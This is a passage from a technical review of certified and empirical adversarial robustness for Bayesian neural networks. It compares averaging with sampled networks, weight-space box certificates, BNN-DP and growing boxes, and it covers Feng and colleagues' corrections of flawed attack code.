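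In the first, ten networks are equally probable, and T contains ten altered images. Each network has one image of its own, on which it gives the true class a probability of 0.1. On every other image it gives 0.9. An attacker who sees the draw always wins by submitting that network's image. An attacker who must choose beforehand wins one time in ten. The averaged probability of the true class is

(0.1 + 9 × 0.9) / 10 = 0.82

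on each of the ten images, so the posterior decision is always right. The chances of success are 1, 0.1 and 0.

In the second, there are two classes, and 90% of the networks give the true class 0.51 everywhere in T. The other 10% also give it 0.51, except on one image that they share, where they give it 0. It doesn't matter whether the attacker sees the draw, because all the vulnerable networks fail on the same image, and the chance of success is 0.1 either way. The averaged probability on that image is

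0.9 × 0.51 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.459

so the posterior decision is wrong. The chances of success are 0.1, 0.1 and 1.

A real system averages a finite number of draws, so it falls between the last two games. If it draws new networks for each query, the attacker's chances are as follows.

| System | Ten networks with separate weak points | 10% of networks with a shared weak point |
|---|---|---|
| One draw, seen by the attacker | 1 | 0.1 |
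| One fresh draw | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Average of 10 fresh draws | 0.002 | 0.65 |
| Average of 100 fresh draws | below 0.001 | above 0.999 |
| Exact average | 0 | 1 |

Averaging more networks removes the attacker's chance of success in one case and makes success almost certain in the other. In the right-hand column, ten draws give the correct answer only if none comes from the vulnerable 10%, which happens 35% of the time. Whether averaging protects a BNN therefore depends on how confident the networks are and whether they fail at the same inputs. Berrada and colleagues point out that their guarantees hold for the true expectation and not for a fixed set of sampled weights, and the table shows why a guarantee for one need not hold for the other.

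The right-hand column also exposes a slip in how Berrada and colleagues compare their requirement with P_safe. They describe the averaged prediction as a less restrictive setting and express it as

P_w( f_w(x̃) ∈ S ) ≥ p_min for every x̃ ∈ T

This formula bounds the fresh-draw risk by 1 − p_min. The inequality proved above shows that it is indeed less restrictive than P_safe ≥ p_min. But the BNN with the shared weak point satisfies both conditions for p_min = 0.9 even though its averaged prediction is wrong. The slip does not affect their certificates, which use the expected softmax.

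The share of failing networks can be much smaller than 10%. If 1% of the networks assign the true class a probability of 0 at a shared input and the rest assign it 0.504, the average is 0.499, so a P_safe of 0.99 does not guarantee a correct decision either. Against the road-sign networks, the attacker wins the first game 2/3 of the time and the second 1/3 of the time. The attacker always wins the third because the averaged decision fails at x″.

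### When P_safe protects a vote or an average

For any number of classes, a majority vote is right on every input in T if P_safe is above one half, because more than half of the networks are then right on all of T. A weaker condition is enough. If the fresh-draw risk ρ is below one half, the wrong networks are a minority at each input, even if they are different networks each time. In the example with ten separate weak points, P_safe is zero, but the vote still favours the true class nine to one. With two classes, ρ must be below one half, because otherwise the vote fails or ties on some input.

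Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove a related result for two classes. For every random choice between classifiers, some deterministic weighted ensemble of them has an adversarial risk at least as low. One way to see why is to have the system output class 1 when the share of networks voting for it exceeds a threshold t, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Suppose the true class is 1 and its share of the vote falls to 0.7 at the worst input in T. The thresholded vote then fails somewhere in T exactly when t is 0.7 or more, which has probability 0.3, the same as the fresh-draw risk. The same calculation works for class 0.

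Averaged over t and the data, the thresholded votes therefore have exactly the same risk as a fresh draw, so at least one threshold has equal or lower risk. That threshold need not be one half, and the result applies to votes, not averaged probabilities. In the example with the shared weak point, a plain majority vote has zero risk, a fresh draw has a risk of 0.1, and the posterior decision fails. Most of this theory covers only two classes. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) began to address the multiclass case with tools from graph theory.

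P_safe protects the averaged decision only if the safe networks are confident enough. Take two classes, write π for P_safe, and suppose that every safe network gives the true class a probability of at least 1/2 + m throughout T. The remaining networks can at worst give it 0. At every input in T, the averaged probability is then at least

π (1/2 + m)

This exceeds one half if and only if

m > (1 − π) / (2π)

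If the margin m is any smaller, the guarantee fails, because the unsafe networks might all give the true class a probability of 0 at an input where the safe ones give it exactly 1/2 + m. Since m cannot exceed 1/2, the condition can hold only if π is above 1/2.

| P_safe | Probability the safe networks must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.833 |
| 0.70 | 0.714 |
| 0.90 | 0.556 |
| 0.98 | 0.510 |
| 1 | 0.500 |

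The safe networks in the second example output 0.51, but with a P_safe of 0.90 they would have needed to output more than 0.556 to guarantee the decision. At the threshold of 0.98 that Wicker and colleagues chose, they would need only slightly more than 0.51, so a threshold this strict nearly guarantees the decision too, at least with two classes. With the loss that requires an averaged probability of 0.75, the safe networks would have to output more than 0.75/π, which is 0.765 at a P_safe of 0.98.

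The argument extends to more classes if the margin is a lead. Suppose that in every safe network the true class is ahead of every other class by at least d. In an unsafe network it can be behind by at most 1. The averaged lead is then at least πd − (1 − π), which is positive if

d > (1 − π) / π

With two classes d equals 2m, and the two conditions agree. At a P_safe of 0.90, a lead of more than 0.11 is enough.

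These conditions assume the worst about the unsafe networks, which may in fact be only slightly wrong or wrong at different inputs. The exact condition at a single input x̃ compares the confidence on each side. With two classes, let r be the share of networks that are wrong there, a the mean probability that the right networks give the true class, and b the mean that the wrong ones give it. The averaged decision is correct if and only if

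(1 − r)(a − 1/2) > r(1/2 − b)

For the ten networks with separate weak points, the left side is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 and the right side is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. At the shared weak point, the left side is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and the right side is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Using this condition as a guarantee requires bounds on the networks' probabilities at every input in T. The certification algorithms of Berrada, Wicker, Adams and their colleagues obtain these bounds in different ways.

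In the other direction, a correct averaged decision says little about the sampled models. If 98% of the networks give the true class 0.49 and the other 2% give it 1, the average is 0.5002 and the decision is right, although nearly every draw is wrong. A higher averaged probability does limit the fresh-draw risk. A wrong network gives the true class at most one half and a right one at most 1, so if a share r of the networks is wrong, the average cannot exceed 1 − r/2. An average of at least L throughout T therefore implies

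ρ ≤ 2(1 − L)

For one speed-limit sign, Wicker and colleagues proved that the averaged probability of the correct class stays above 0.81 when every pixel may change by up to 2/255. A network freshly drawn from that BNN would therefore be wrong at most 38% of the time, whichever image in the set the attacker submits. The averaged probability gives no such bound on P_safe. The ten networks with separate weak points average 0.82 on each of the ten altered images, yet every network is vulnerable.

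## Certified bounds for both definitions, 2020 to 2026

Sampling networks one at a time gives an estimate of P_safe, with some chance of error. In *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) instead searched for regions of weight space in which every network is safe. The posterior probability of these regions is a proven lower bound on P_safe. Wicker and colleagues (2023) added upper bounds and applied the same technique to the posterior predictive.

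### Safe weights

Let H be the set of all weights whose network keeps its output in the safe set S for every input in T. Then

P_safe = ∫_H p(w | D) dw

Nobody can compute H exactly for a realistic network, but the probability of any part of H is a lower bound on P_safe. Wicker and colleagues build H up from boxes, where a box gives each weight its own interval:

1. Draw a set of weights from the posterior.
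2. Build a box around it by letting each weight vary by γ standard deviations in either direction.
3. Compute limits on the outputs of all networks in the box, for all inputs in T.
4. Keep the box if these limits lie inside S.
5. Repeat, and add up the posterior probabilities of the boxes kept.

The last step is easy for a variational posterior with independent Gaussian weights, because the probability of a box is the product of the probabilities that each weight falls in its interval. The boxes must not overlap, or the sum of their probabilities would count some regions twice.

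### Interval and linear propagation

Step 3 is the hard step because the inputs and weights vary together. Interval bound propagation carries lower and upper bounds through the network layer by layer. When an interval of weights multiplies an interval of inputs, the smallest and largest products occur at the intervals' endpoints, so comparing four products is enough to find them.

Take a network with one input x and two weights, which gives the correct class the lead

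m = ReLU(w₁x) − ReLU(w₂x)

where ReLU(z) is the larger of z and 0. Let T be the interval from 0.4 to 0.6, and let the box be 1.9 ≤ w₁ ≤ 2.1 and 0.9 ≤ w₂ ≤ 1.1. Then w₁x lies between 0.76 and 1.26, and w₂x between 0.36 and 0.66. Both are positive, so the ReLU leaves them unchanged, and the lead is at least 0.76 − 0.66 = 0.10. Every network in the box is therefore correct on all of T. If the weights are independent Gaussians with means 2 and 1 and a standard deviation of 0.05, each interval has a probability of 0.954. The box has a probability of 0.954² ≈ 0.91, so P_safe is at least 0.91.

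The limit of 0.10 is lower than the true minimum, 0.4 × (1.9 − 1.1) = 0.32, because it combines x = 0.4 in one product with x = 0.6 in the other, and no single input has both values. If T runs from 0.3 to 0.7, the interval method returns a minimum lead of −0.20 and has to reject the box, although the true minimum is still positive, at 0.24.

Linear bound propagation avoids this loss by keeping x as a variable. It uses w₁x ≥ 1.9x and w₂x ≤ 1.1x, so the lead is at least 0.8x, which is never below 0.24 on the larger T. In a deep network, it is no longer exact because it has to replace each ReLU, and each product of an uncertain weight and an uncertain activation, with linear bounds. In the 2020 tests on aircraft collision avoidance, it took about five times as long as interval propagation and gave slightly higher bounds.

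### Adding up the boxes

Some boxes contain only unsafe networks. One way to prove this is to find a single adversarial input that every network in the box gets wrong. If the safe boxes Hᵢ and the unsafe boxes Kᵢ do not overlap, then

Σ P(Hᵢ) ≤ P_safe ≤ 1 − Σ P(Kᵢ)

The posterior predictive needs no division into safe and unsafe. For any set of non-overlapping boxes Jᵢ, the averaged probability of class c is, at every input in T, at least

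Σ P(Jᵢ) · min σ_c(f_w(x̃)) + 0 · (1 − Σ P(Jᵢ))

where σ_c is the softmax probability of class c, and the minimum runs over all weights in the box and all inputs in T. The last term assumes the worst about the posterior mass that no box covers, namely that all those networks give class c a probability of 0. The upper bound uses the maximum in each box and counts the uncovered mass as 1.

In the following invented example there are two classes, and the boxes cover 90% of the posterior.

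| Region of weight space | Posterior probability | Lowest probability of the true class | Highest | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.95 | safe |
| Box 2 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.90 | safe |
| Box 3 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.40 | unsafe |
| Not covered | 0.10 | 0 | 1 | unknown |

P_safe lies between 0.75 and 0.85. The averaged probability of the true class is at least 0.40 + 0.15 + 0.015 = 0.565 and at most 0.475 + 0.225 + 0.06 + 0.10 = 0.86. The lower bound exceeds one half, so the posterior decision is correct on all of T. If every box contained the same networks but had half its probability, the lower bound would fall to 0.28, which is too low to certify the decision.

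The formula for the posterior predictive takes the worst input separately for each box and then averages the results, whereas a real attacker must use one input against the whole average. The bound therefore leaves out the protection that averaging provides, and adding more boxes does not fix this. For the ten networks with separate weak points, the formula gives a lower bound of 0.1, the lowest probability of each network, although the true average never falls below 0.82.

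HMC returns a finite list of networks, so the boxes need no width. Wicker and colleagues set γ to zero, verify each listed network separately, and weight it by its share of the total probability, which leaves no mass on the list uncovered. With HMC, certification took 0.073 seconds per bound on the collision-avoidance networks described below, compared with 0.544 seconds for variational inference. The certificate holds exactly for a system that stores and averages the listed networks, but for the true posterior it is only an estimate from a sample, as with Cardelli and colleagues, even if every listed network passes.

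### An error in the 2020 code

While preparing their own comparison, Batten and colleagues found that the code released with the 2020 paper added and multiplied in the wrong order. For each weight, it added the intervals across all boxes, and then it multiplied over the weights.

Suppose there are two weights and two safe boxes. Box 1 contains the lower half of each weight's distribution and Box 2 the upper half. Each box has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the correct sum is 0.5. The code would have computed (0.5 + 0.5) × (0.5 + 0.5) = 1, which includes networks with one low and one high weight that nobody had checked.

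The published method is correct, but the reported values of P_safe are too high. They include lower bounds of 0.97 to 0.9999 for a collision-avoidance network with 512 hidden units, and bounds above 0.9 for more than half of 100 MNIST images. The claim that the method certifies BNNs with millions of weights relies on the same code.

### Why coverage becomes hard

A box must contain all the weights at once, so its probability shrinks with every weight added. Batten and colleagues give the example of 1,000 weights and a box that extends three standard deviations either side of the posterior mean, where its probability is highest. Each interval has a probability of about 0.997, but the whole box has a probability of only about 0.07.

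Using more boxes does not solve the problem. Wicker and colleagues estimate that the number of samples must grow with the square of the number of hidden neurons, while Batten and colleagues conclude that, at a fixed width, it must grow exponentially with the number of weights. The product formula supports exponential growth, because if one box can hold at most a share pⁿ of the posterior, covering most of the posterior takes on the order of 1/pⁿ boxes.

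Widening the boxes works better, at least at first. To hold 98% of the posterior, a single central box needs a half-width of 2.3 standard deviations for one weight, 4.3 for about a thousand weights and 5.6 for a million. But with a million weights, the propagation step then has to allow for every weight being 5.6 standard deviations from its mean in the most harmful direction. The limits on the output soon become too wide to prove anything.

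This is much less of a problem if the standard deviations are tiny. Batten and colleagues measured about 0.00001 for the MNIST networks from the 2020 paper, so moving a weight by 5.6 standard deviations changes it by less than 0.0001. Such a BNN is close to a single ordinary network. For one of these networks, with 256 hidden units, 89.1% of the correctly classified images had a certified value either above 99.9% or below 0.1%. For a single ordinary network, the value would always be 0% or 100%. So the BNNs that are easiest to certify have the least posterior uncertainty, and results for them are poor evidence about BNNs whose sampled models differ substantially.

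### The collision-avoidance study

The most extensive experiment in the 2023 paper concerns a system that advises a pilot how to turn when another aircraft approaches. The system has five outputs: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. Wicker and colleagues trained 40 BNNs, each with one hidden layer of 125 units, on separate parts of the data, following the design of an earlier system. They divided the entire input space into about 1.8 million regions and used each region as an allowed set T, with the labelled advice as the correct class.

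With thresholds on P_safe of 0.98 for safe and 0.05 for unsafe, about 74% of the regions were provably safe, about 20% were provably unsafe and 6% were undecided. The system's accuracy was 92%. The two strong turns had the worst results, with only a little over half of their regions safe and more than a third unsafe. Wicker and colleagues suspect this is because the dataset contains fewer examples of strong turns. The whole computation took 61 hours on parallel hardware.

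They infer from the difference between 92% and 74% that roughly 18% of the decisions are correct but not robust. That figure counts all the undecided regions as not robust. If those regions are safe, the share is about 12%.

More seriously, the settings in the paper cannot have produced these results. Wicker and colleagues report using five boxes with a half-width of 2.5 standard deviations. A network with four inputs, 125 hidden units and five outputs has 1,255 weights and biases. By their formula, a box of that width has a probability of at most 0.9876¹²⁵⁵, or about 0.00000015. Five boxes cover less than a millionth of the posterior, so no region could be proved safe at 0.98 or unsafe at 0.05, and all 1.8 million would be undecided.

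The boxes may have been wider than the paper states, or the code may have made a mistake like the one in the 2020 version. Batten and colleagues' correction covers only the older code. Until someone reruns the study, the 74% and 20% figures are better read as an illustration of what a certified safety report could look like than as established properties of these networks.

Wicker and colleagues also bounded the posterior decision on a coarser set of regions. The upper and lower bounds differed by 0.08 on average for variational inference and by 0.11 for HMC, where the largest difference was 0.72. The variational figure is again hard to explain, because the bounds must differ by at least the posterior mass outside the boxes. A difference of 0.08 therefore requires boxes that cover at least 92% of the posterior. The HMC figures do not have this problem, because boxes of zero width leave no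 mass uncovered.

HMC had the higher average lower bound, which Wicker and colleagues took as a sign of greater robustness. The comparison is weak evidence that HMC networks are more robust, because a lower bound depends on both the network's robustness and the tightness of the method, and the method treats the two kinds of posterior differently.

### Digits and traffic signs

For MNIST, Wicker and colleagues used a variational BNN with one hidden layer of 128 units and about 102,000 weights, and bounded the averaged probability of the correct digit on 1,000 test images. The mean lower bound across these images stayed above one half up to a radius of 0.075, a quarter of the radius usually used in attacks on MNIST. They describe the BNN as robust "on average" at that radius. The share of images certified can't be inferred from this mean, which can exceed one half even if nearly half of the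 individual bounds are zero.

They also tested whether the same BNN stays uncertain on pictures of clothing, which have no correct digit label. Up to a radius of 0.06, the bounds showed that, on average, no attacker could push any digit's averaged probability above 0.4, but at 0.10 the bounds gave no guarantee.

The traffic-sign network was convolutional, with 471,000 parameters and two classes. Wicker and colleagues report certifying 53.8% of 250 test images as correctly classified at a radius of 2/255. They also report certified uncertainty for 398 of 400 images of random noise, eight of ten nonsense signs and nine of ten foreign signs. Each certificate took 34 seconds on average.

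These results are also doubtful given the stated settings. The MNIST experiments used five boxes of 2.5 standard deviations, and the traffic-sign experiments three boxes of 3 standard deviations. With so many weights, the boxes would have a combined probability below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰, and the formula would return a lower bound of practically 0 and an upper bound of practically 1 for every image. The lower bound of 0.81 for one speed-limit sign comes from the traffic-sign experiments, so both that bound and the 38% limit on the fresh-draw risk derived from it are unconfirmed.

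### Averaging one layer at a time

The method of Adams and colleagues, BNN-DP, avoids boxes in weight space altogether. It bounds only the posterior predictive, and does so by dynamic programming, which splits a large problem into a chain of smaller ones. The chain here runs backwards through the layers. For the last layer, V_K(z) is the expected output of the BNN when the last hidden layer has the values z. Each earlier function averages over the weights of one more layer:

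V_{k−1}(z) = E_{W_{k−1}}[ V_k( ReLU(W_{k−1}z) ) ]

The formula leaves out the bias terms. At the start of the network, V₀(x) is the average output for input x. This works because the weights of different layers are independent in the usual variational posterior.

The gain comes from the averaging. If a layer's weights are Gaussian, the input to each of its units is also Gaussian, with some mean μ and standard deviation σ. The expected value after the ReLU then has an exact formula:

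E[ ReLU(ζ) ] = μ Φ(μ/σ) + σ φ(μ/σ)

where Φ and φ are the standard normal distribution function and density. For μ = 0 and σ = 1 the result is 0.40. An interval method that covers three standard deviations would have to pass on everything from 0 to 3.

In the two-weight network above, with T from 0.3 to 0.7, linear propagation over the box bounded the lead between 0.24 and 0.84, and the box left 9% of the posterior uncovered. Averaging removes the uncertainty in the weights, so the average lead is 2x − x = x, apart from a negligible correction for negative weights, and lies between 0.3 and 0.7.

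In deeper networks the functions V_k are not linear, so Adams and colleagues bound each one above and below by piecewise linear functions. They divide the possible values of each hidden layer into a central region, which holds nearly all the probability, and the remainder. For classification, they also take the lowest and highest softmax value in each region of the output layer and weight them by the region's probability. Using more regions tightens the bounds, but the computation required can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. In almost all their experiments, two regions per hidden layer were enough.

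The BNN-DP paper compares its method with that of Berrada and colleagues, which restricts each weight to a fixed range and so cuts off the tails of the Gaussian. For a network with two hidden layers of 48 neurons, a cut at three standard deviations leaves only 0.1% of the original posterior's probability mass. The resulting certificate is valid for the truncated BNN but not for the full one, whereas BNN-DP covers the full Gaussian posterior.

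The table gives the largest radius at which each method could prove that the decision stays the same, averaged over 100 test images.

| Network | BNN-DP | Berrada and colleagues, cut at 3 standard deviations | Cut at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer of 64 | 0.0150 | 0.0102 | 0.0090 |
| MNIST, one hidden layer of 512 | 0.0131 | 0.0073 | 0.0070 |
| MNIST, two hidden layers of 256 | 0.0049 | 0.0023 | 0.0023 |
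| MNIST, three hidden layers of 64 | 0.0032 | 0.0016 | 0.0014 |
| CIFAR-10, three convolutional layers | 0.00011 | 0.00021 | 0.00019 |

For fully connected networks on MNIST and FashionMNIST, BNN-DP certified radii between 1.1 and 2.5 times as large as the older method's. Adams and colleagues report bounds up to four orders of magnitude tighter, but those gains come from regression. In the most extreme regression case, BNN-DP left the average output uncertain by about 69, compared with several million for the older method, and probably neither bound is useful.

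On the convolutional networks, by contrast, the older method gave larger radii than BNN-DP. Adams and colleagues attribute this to the shrinking share of the posterior that the older method covers. BNN-DP was much faster, taking 3.7 seconds on FashionMNIST compared with 319 to 546 for the older method, and 1.8 seconds on CIFAR-10 compared with 201 to 251.

All these radii are small. An ordinary image file stores each pixel at one of 256 levels, so the smallest possible change to a pixel is 1/255, or about 0.004. A radius of 0.015 on MNIST allows each pixel to change by up to three levels. A radius of 0.00011 on CIFAR-10 is less than a thirtieth of one level, so the certified set contains no altered image that such a file could store. The usual attack radius for CIFAR-10, 8/255, is almost 300 times as large.

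### Boxes that grow

Batten and colleagues kept the weight-space method for P_safe and improved how the boxes are chosen. A fixed width is too small for some images, so the boxes leave out probability that could be certified, and too large for others, so every box fails verification. Their first algorithm, Pure Iterative Expansion (PIE), starts with a small box around each sampled weight vector, enlarges it until the verifier can no longer prove it safe, and counts the last box that passed toward the bound.

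Gradient-guided Iterative Expansion (GIE) also uses the gradient of the correct class's lead with respect to each weight. If raising a weight increases the lead, the box extends further up than down in that weight's dimension. If a weight has no effect, for example because it feeds an inactive ReLU, the box extends further in both directions. Computing the gradients adds at most 3.3% to the running time.

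PIE can never do worse than fixed boxes on the same draws, because it starts with the same box and replaces it only with a larger safe one. Batten and colleagues claim this for GIE too, but their proof does not apply to it because GIE's first box is already larger than the fixed one and can fail where the fixed one would pass.

In the experiments, each method had the same limit on verifier calls. Batten and colleagues corrected the code error and used a search to tune the width of the fixed boxes. The table gives the average lower bound on P_safe for MNIST, in percent. The numbers of weights follow from the layer sizes.

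| Hidden layers | Weights | Typical standard deviation of a weight | Radius | Fixed boxes | PIE | GIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 128 | 102,000 | 0.00001 | 0.025 | 26.0 | 56.9 | 58.4 |
| 1 × 512 | 407,000 | 0.00001 | 0.025 | 10.0 | 35.0 | 37.3 |
| 2 × 256 | 269,000 | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 72.0 | 74.0 | 74.0 |
| 2 × 512 | 670,000 | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 22.0 | 22.0 | 26.1 |
| 2 × 1024 | 1,864,000 | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
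| 2 × 50 | 42,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 58.6 | 67.3 | 71.8 |
| 2 × 150 | 142,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 49.8 | 54.9 | 56.4 |

Growing the boxes more than doubled the bounds for networks with one hidden layer but helped much less with two. The choice of direction can greatly affect the bound for an individual image. For one CIFAR-10 image, the bound rose from 36.5% to 97.8% when the boxes followed the gradient.

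The bottom two rows are the most informative about BNNs, because Batten and colleagues trained those networks to have a posterior about a hundred times as wide. For the network with 142,000 weights, they certified an average lower bound on P_safe of 56.4% at a radius of 0.001, about a quarter of one pixel level. For the largest network, the lower bound was zero, which is compatible with any value of P_safe and so does not show that the network is unsafe. For most of the networks, sampled models passed the verifier more often than the certified bounds guarantee, so the bounds are low partly because of the method.

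They also raised the average bound from 22.0% to 35.6% for a CIFAR-10 network in which only the last three layers were Bayesian. Their results list a radius of zero for this network, which would mean the bound applies only to unaltered images.

### Training for certification

In the 2023 and 2024 results, certification reached networks with a few hundred thousand uncertain weights, provided that the posterior was narrow or the radius was below one pixel level. Batten and colleagues expect larger networks to remain difficult to certify because having more weights reduces the probability of each box, and propagation through larger networks gives looser bounds. They suggest tighter verifiers as the remedy.

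Training can also make certification easier, but it can reduce accuracy. For the MNIST and traffic-sign networks in the 2023 paper, Wicker and colleagues used a training method that builds the worst-case outputs over T into the likelihood. Without it, the traffic-sign network was 98% accurate, but they could not certify any images. With it, they reported the certificates above, but accuracy fell to between 72% and 74%, which they considered too low for deployment.

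*Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (2025) describes another approach for BNNs, which draws several sets of weights during training and applies interval propagation to each resulting network. The paper's own method, CIVET, also reduces training a random network to training deterministic ones, but for variational autoencoders. These models compress an input into a short random code and reconstruct the input from that code, so a certificate has to cover randomness in the code rather than in every weight.

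## Re-evaluation of decisions and of uncertainty, 2024 to 2026

None of the image certificates above extends to the radii commonly used in attack research, so the evidence at those radii comes from attacks. Feng and colleagues re-examined three earlier claims of robustness, corrected errors in the published code, and attacked BNNs they trained themselves. They concluded that being Bayesian does not by itself make a network meaningfully robust.

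They tested the posterior decision, averaged over 100 draws, with a white-box PGD attack on the loss of the averaged prediction. The attack took 40 steps and estimated the average from 10 draws at each step. Ten draws give a noisy estimate, but the noise can hardly make a BNN look less robust than it is, because an altered image counts as a successful attack only if the 100-draw prediction is wrong.

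### Errors in the earlier code

All the earlier code they examined applied the softmax function twice. BNN code returns probabilities, because the averaging has to come after the softmax, but standard attack libraries take raw scores as input and apply the softmax themselves. If a ten-class BNN is certain of the right answer, it outputs a 1 and nine 0s. A second softmax turns the 1 into 0.23, which gives a loss of 1.46. If the BNN is certain of a wrong answer, the second softmax gives the true class 0.085, for a loss of 2.46. The attack therefore uses a loss that stays between 1.46 and 2.46, whereas the correct loss ranges from zero to infinity.

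The duplicate softmax does less harm when there are only two classes. The second softmax maps the true class's probability p to a value that still increases with p, so the gradient keeps its direction, and FGSM and PGD use only the sign of each gradient entry. In Smith and Gal's cats-and-dogs task, the other two errors in their code probably mattered more.

One of those concerned batch normalisation, a layer that rescales a network's internal values. During training it uses the mean and variance of the current batch of images, and at test time it should use stored values. Smith and Gal left it in training mode and ran the clean, noisy and adversarial images through the network in separate groups. The output for each image therefore depended on its group, and the detector may have picked up that difference. They also clipped the noisy images to the range 0 to 1, although the pixels ran from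 0 to 255. This erased nearly all their content and gave them a very low uncertainty. Because the noisy images served as harmless examples, the uncertainty of the adversarial images looked high by comparison.

After correcting these errors, Feng and colleagues found that rejecting the most uncertain images no longer improved accuracy on the rest. They then used a stronger attack at the same radius of 10/255, which first targeted the network with dropout switched off and then took 40 steps to lower the dropout model's uncertainty. The attack cut the model's accuracy to 2% and also evaded the detector.

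The experiments of Carbone and colleagues and Bortolussi and colleagues had two further problems. The code averaged the gradients of the sampled models, so it attacked their average loss. The networks also produced such large raw scores that many gradients vanished numerically, as Gubri and colleagues had already found in the same models.

To fix this, the attack divided the raw scores by 100. A lead of 200 becomes a lead of 2, which leaves a usable gradient. Dividing the scores never changes the first-ranked class of a single network, but it can change the averaged decision because very confident networks lose influence. This does not invalidate the result, because the altered images still had to fool the original BNN, whose scores were not divided.

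The third claim came from Jiaru Zhang and colleagues, who in 2021 proposed a training penalty meant to make BNNs more robust. Their evaluation took the gradient from one randomly chosen sampled model at each step. The PGD step size was also far too large. It is 10,000 in the text of the re-evaluation and 100,000 in the printed code, while the radii were well below 1. With a step that large, every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves to one end of its allowed range at every step, so the attack can only move between corners of the allowed set. In the corrected attack, Feng and colleagues averaged 20 draws, removed the duplicate softmax and set the step to a tenth of the radius.

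The table gives robust accuracy on MNIST in percent.

| Model | Attack | Radius, before / after | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | FGSM | 0.1 / 0.3 | 96.0 | 11.62 |
| HMC | PGD | 0.1 / 0.3 | 97.0 | 2.19 |
| Variational | FGSM | 0.1 / 0.3 | 93.6 | 51.45 |
| Variational | PGD | 0.1 / 0.3 | 93.8 | 0.07 |
| Variational with penalty | FGSM | 0.16 / 0.16 | 44.23 | 24.04 |
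| Variational with penalty | PGD | 0.16 / 0.16 | 11.38 | 4.22 |
| Variational with penalty | FGSM | 0.3 / 0.3 | 25.30 | 8.63 |
| Variational with penalty | PGD | 0.3 / 0.3 | 3.64 | 0.04 |

Accuracy fell from 97.0% to 2.19% in the re-evaluation, but the two figures were measured under different attack settings. Carbone's group used a radius of 0.1 and 15 PGD steps, while the re-evaluation used 40 steps and, according to its appendix, a radius of 0.3. Some of the drop must come from the larger radius, at which ordinary networks also fail. The original figure was too high even at 0.1, because random sign changes at that radius had already reduced the HMC model's accuracy to 85.0%. The model's accuracy under the corrected attack at 0.1 is unknown. The result therefore refutes robustness at the customary radius of 0.3, but how much of the drop came from the coding errors remains uncertain.

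The rows for the penalty hold the radius fixed, but several attack settings changed together, so the drop cannot be attributed to the single random draw alone. There was also little robustness to refute, since even the faulty PGD attack left only 11.38% accuracy at radius 0.16, where Zhang's group had claimed the largest benefit.

The attack code for a 2021 paper by Wicker and colleagues on training BNNs for certification has the same duplicate softmax and averaged gradients. The paper reported 40% robust accuracy for an HMC model on FashionMNIST at a radius of 0.1. Feng and colleagues expect about 6% after correction. They don't report rerunning that model, so they apparently base this estimate on their own HMC network.

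They call the theory behind the vanishing-gradient theorem correct in the infinite limit and object only to the experiments offered in support of it. The theorem concerns infinitely wide networks, so it is compatible with a 2% robust accuracy for a finite one.

Their recommendations for future work would have exposed most of these errors early. One is to monitor the gradients during the attack, because they should never vanish. Another is to enlarge the radius until the model breaks. At a radius of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image with pixels between 0 and 1 into uniform grey, so accuracy well above chance there only shows that the attack missed adversarial examples that exist. If a BNN survives, they suggest attacking a few fixed sampled models and testing the resulting adversarial examples on the whole BNN.

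### New BNNs at the customary radii

For their own evaluation, they trained BNNs with HMC, Monte Carlo dropout, variational inference with the usual independent Gaussians, and function-space variational inference (FSVI), which compares distributions over the functions a network computes instead of distributions over its weights. They regarded FSVI as the state of the art for uncertainty estimates. The table gives robust accuracy in percent for a small convolutional network on MNIST and FashionMNIST, and for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. HMC required too much computation for the larger network.

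| Method | MNIST, 0.3: FGSM | PGD | FashionMNIST, 0.1: FGSM | PGD | CIFAR-10, 8/255: FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 21.44 | 0.57 | 32.79 | 6.73 | – | – |
| Dropout | 10.19 | 0.52 | 18.45 | 5.37 | 26.45 | 4.23 |
| Gaussian variational | 2.60 | 0.64 | 13.95 | 5.50 | 37.17 | 5.25 |
| FSVI | 41.94 | 0.60 | 23.93 | 5.45 | 43.85 | 5.18 |
| Deterministic | 37.18 | 1.10 | 34.73 | 8.02 | 23.95 | 4.74 |

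Under PGD, no BNN differs much from the deterministic network, which does slightly better on the first two datasets. Under FGSM, however, all three BNNs beat the deterministic network on CIFAR-10, FSVI by 20 points, so an experimenter who used only FGSM would have reported a Bayesian advantage.

These radii are large enough to break every model tested, so they can be used to refute a claim of strong robustness but are poor for ranking models. If two networks both score below 1%, one could still be much harder to attack at a third of the radius. The appendix therefore varies the radius, prior variance, learning rate and other training settings. At small radii, robust accuracy depended heavily on these settings and on the random seed, and the BNNs showed no marked advantage over deterministic networks. In a 2021 doctoral thesis, Blaas had similarly found no difference in robustness between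 an HMC network and a deterministic one on MNIST and FashionMNIST.

The HMC results matter most for claims about Bayesian inference itself, but they are the most poorly documented part of the study. The appendix describes an HMC network trained on 10,000 MNIST images with an accuracy of around 96%, whereas the one in the main results is 99.26% accurate. According to the discussion, the network has about 100,000 parameters, but the layers listed in the appendix add up to more than 400,000. The chain described in the appendix is also short, with 100 recorded draws after 100 warm-up draws, each from 20 steps of size 0.001, so it may have explored only a small part of the posterior. Feng and colleagues leave open whether larger HMC networks are robust.

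### Systems that may reject an input

To test whether uncertainty can serve as an alarm, Feng and colleagues rank the test images by the entropy of the averaged prediction, reject the r% with the highest entropy, and compute the accuracy A(r) on the rest. They also looked at mutual information as the measure of uncertainty and saw no advantage in it. Average selective accuracy summarises the curve:

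ASA = (1/100) · Σ A(r), for r = 0, 1, …, 99

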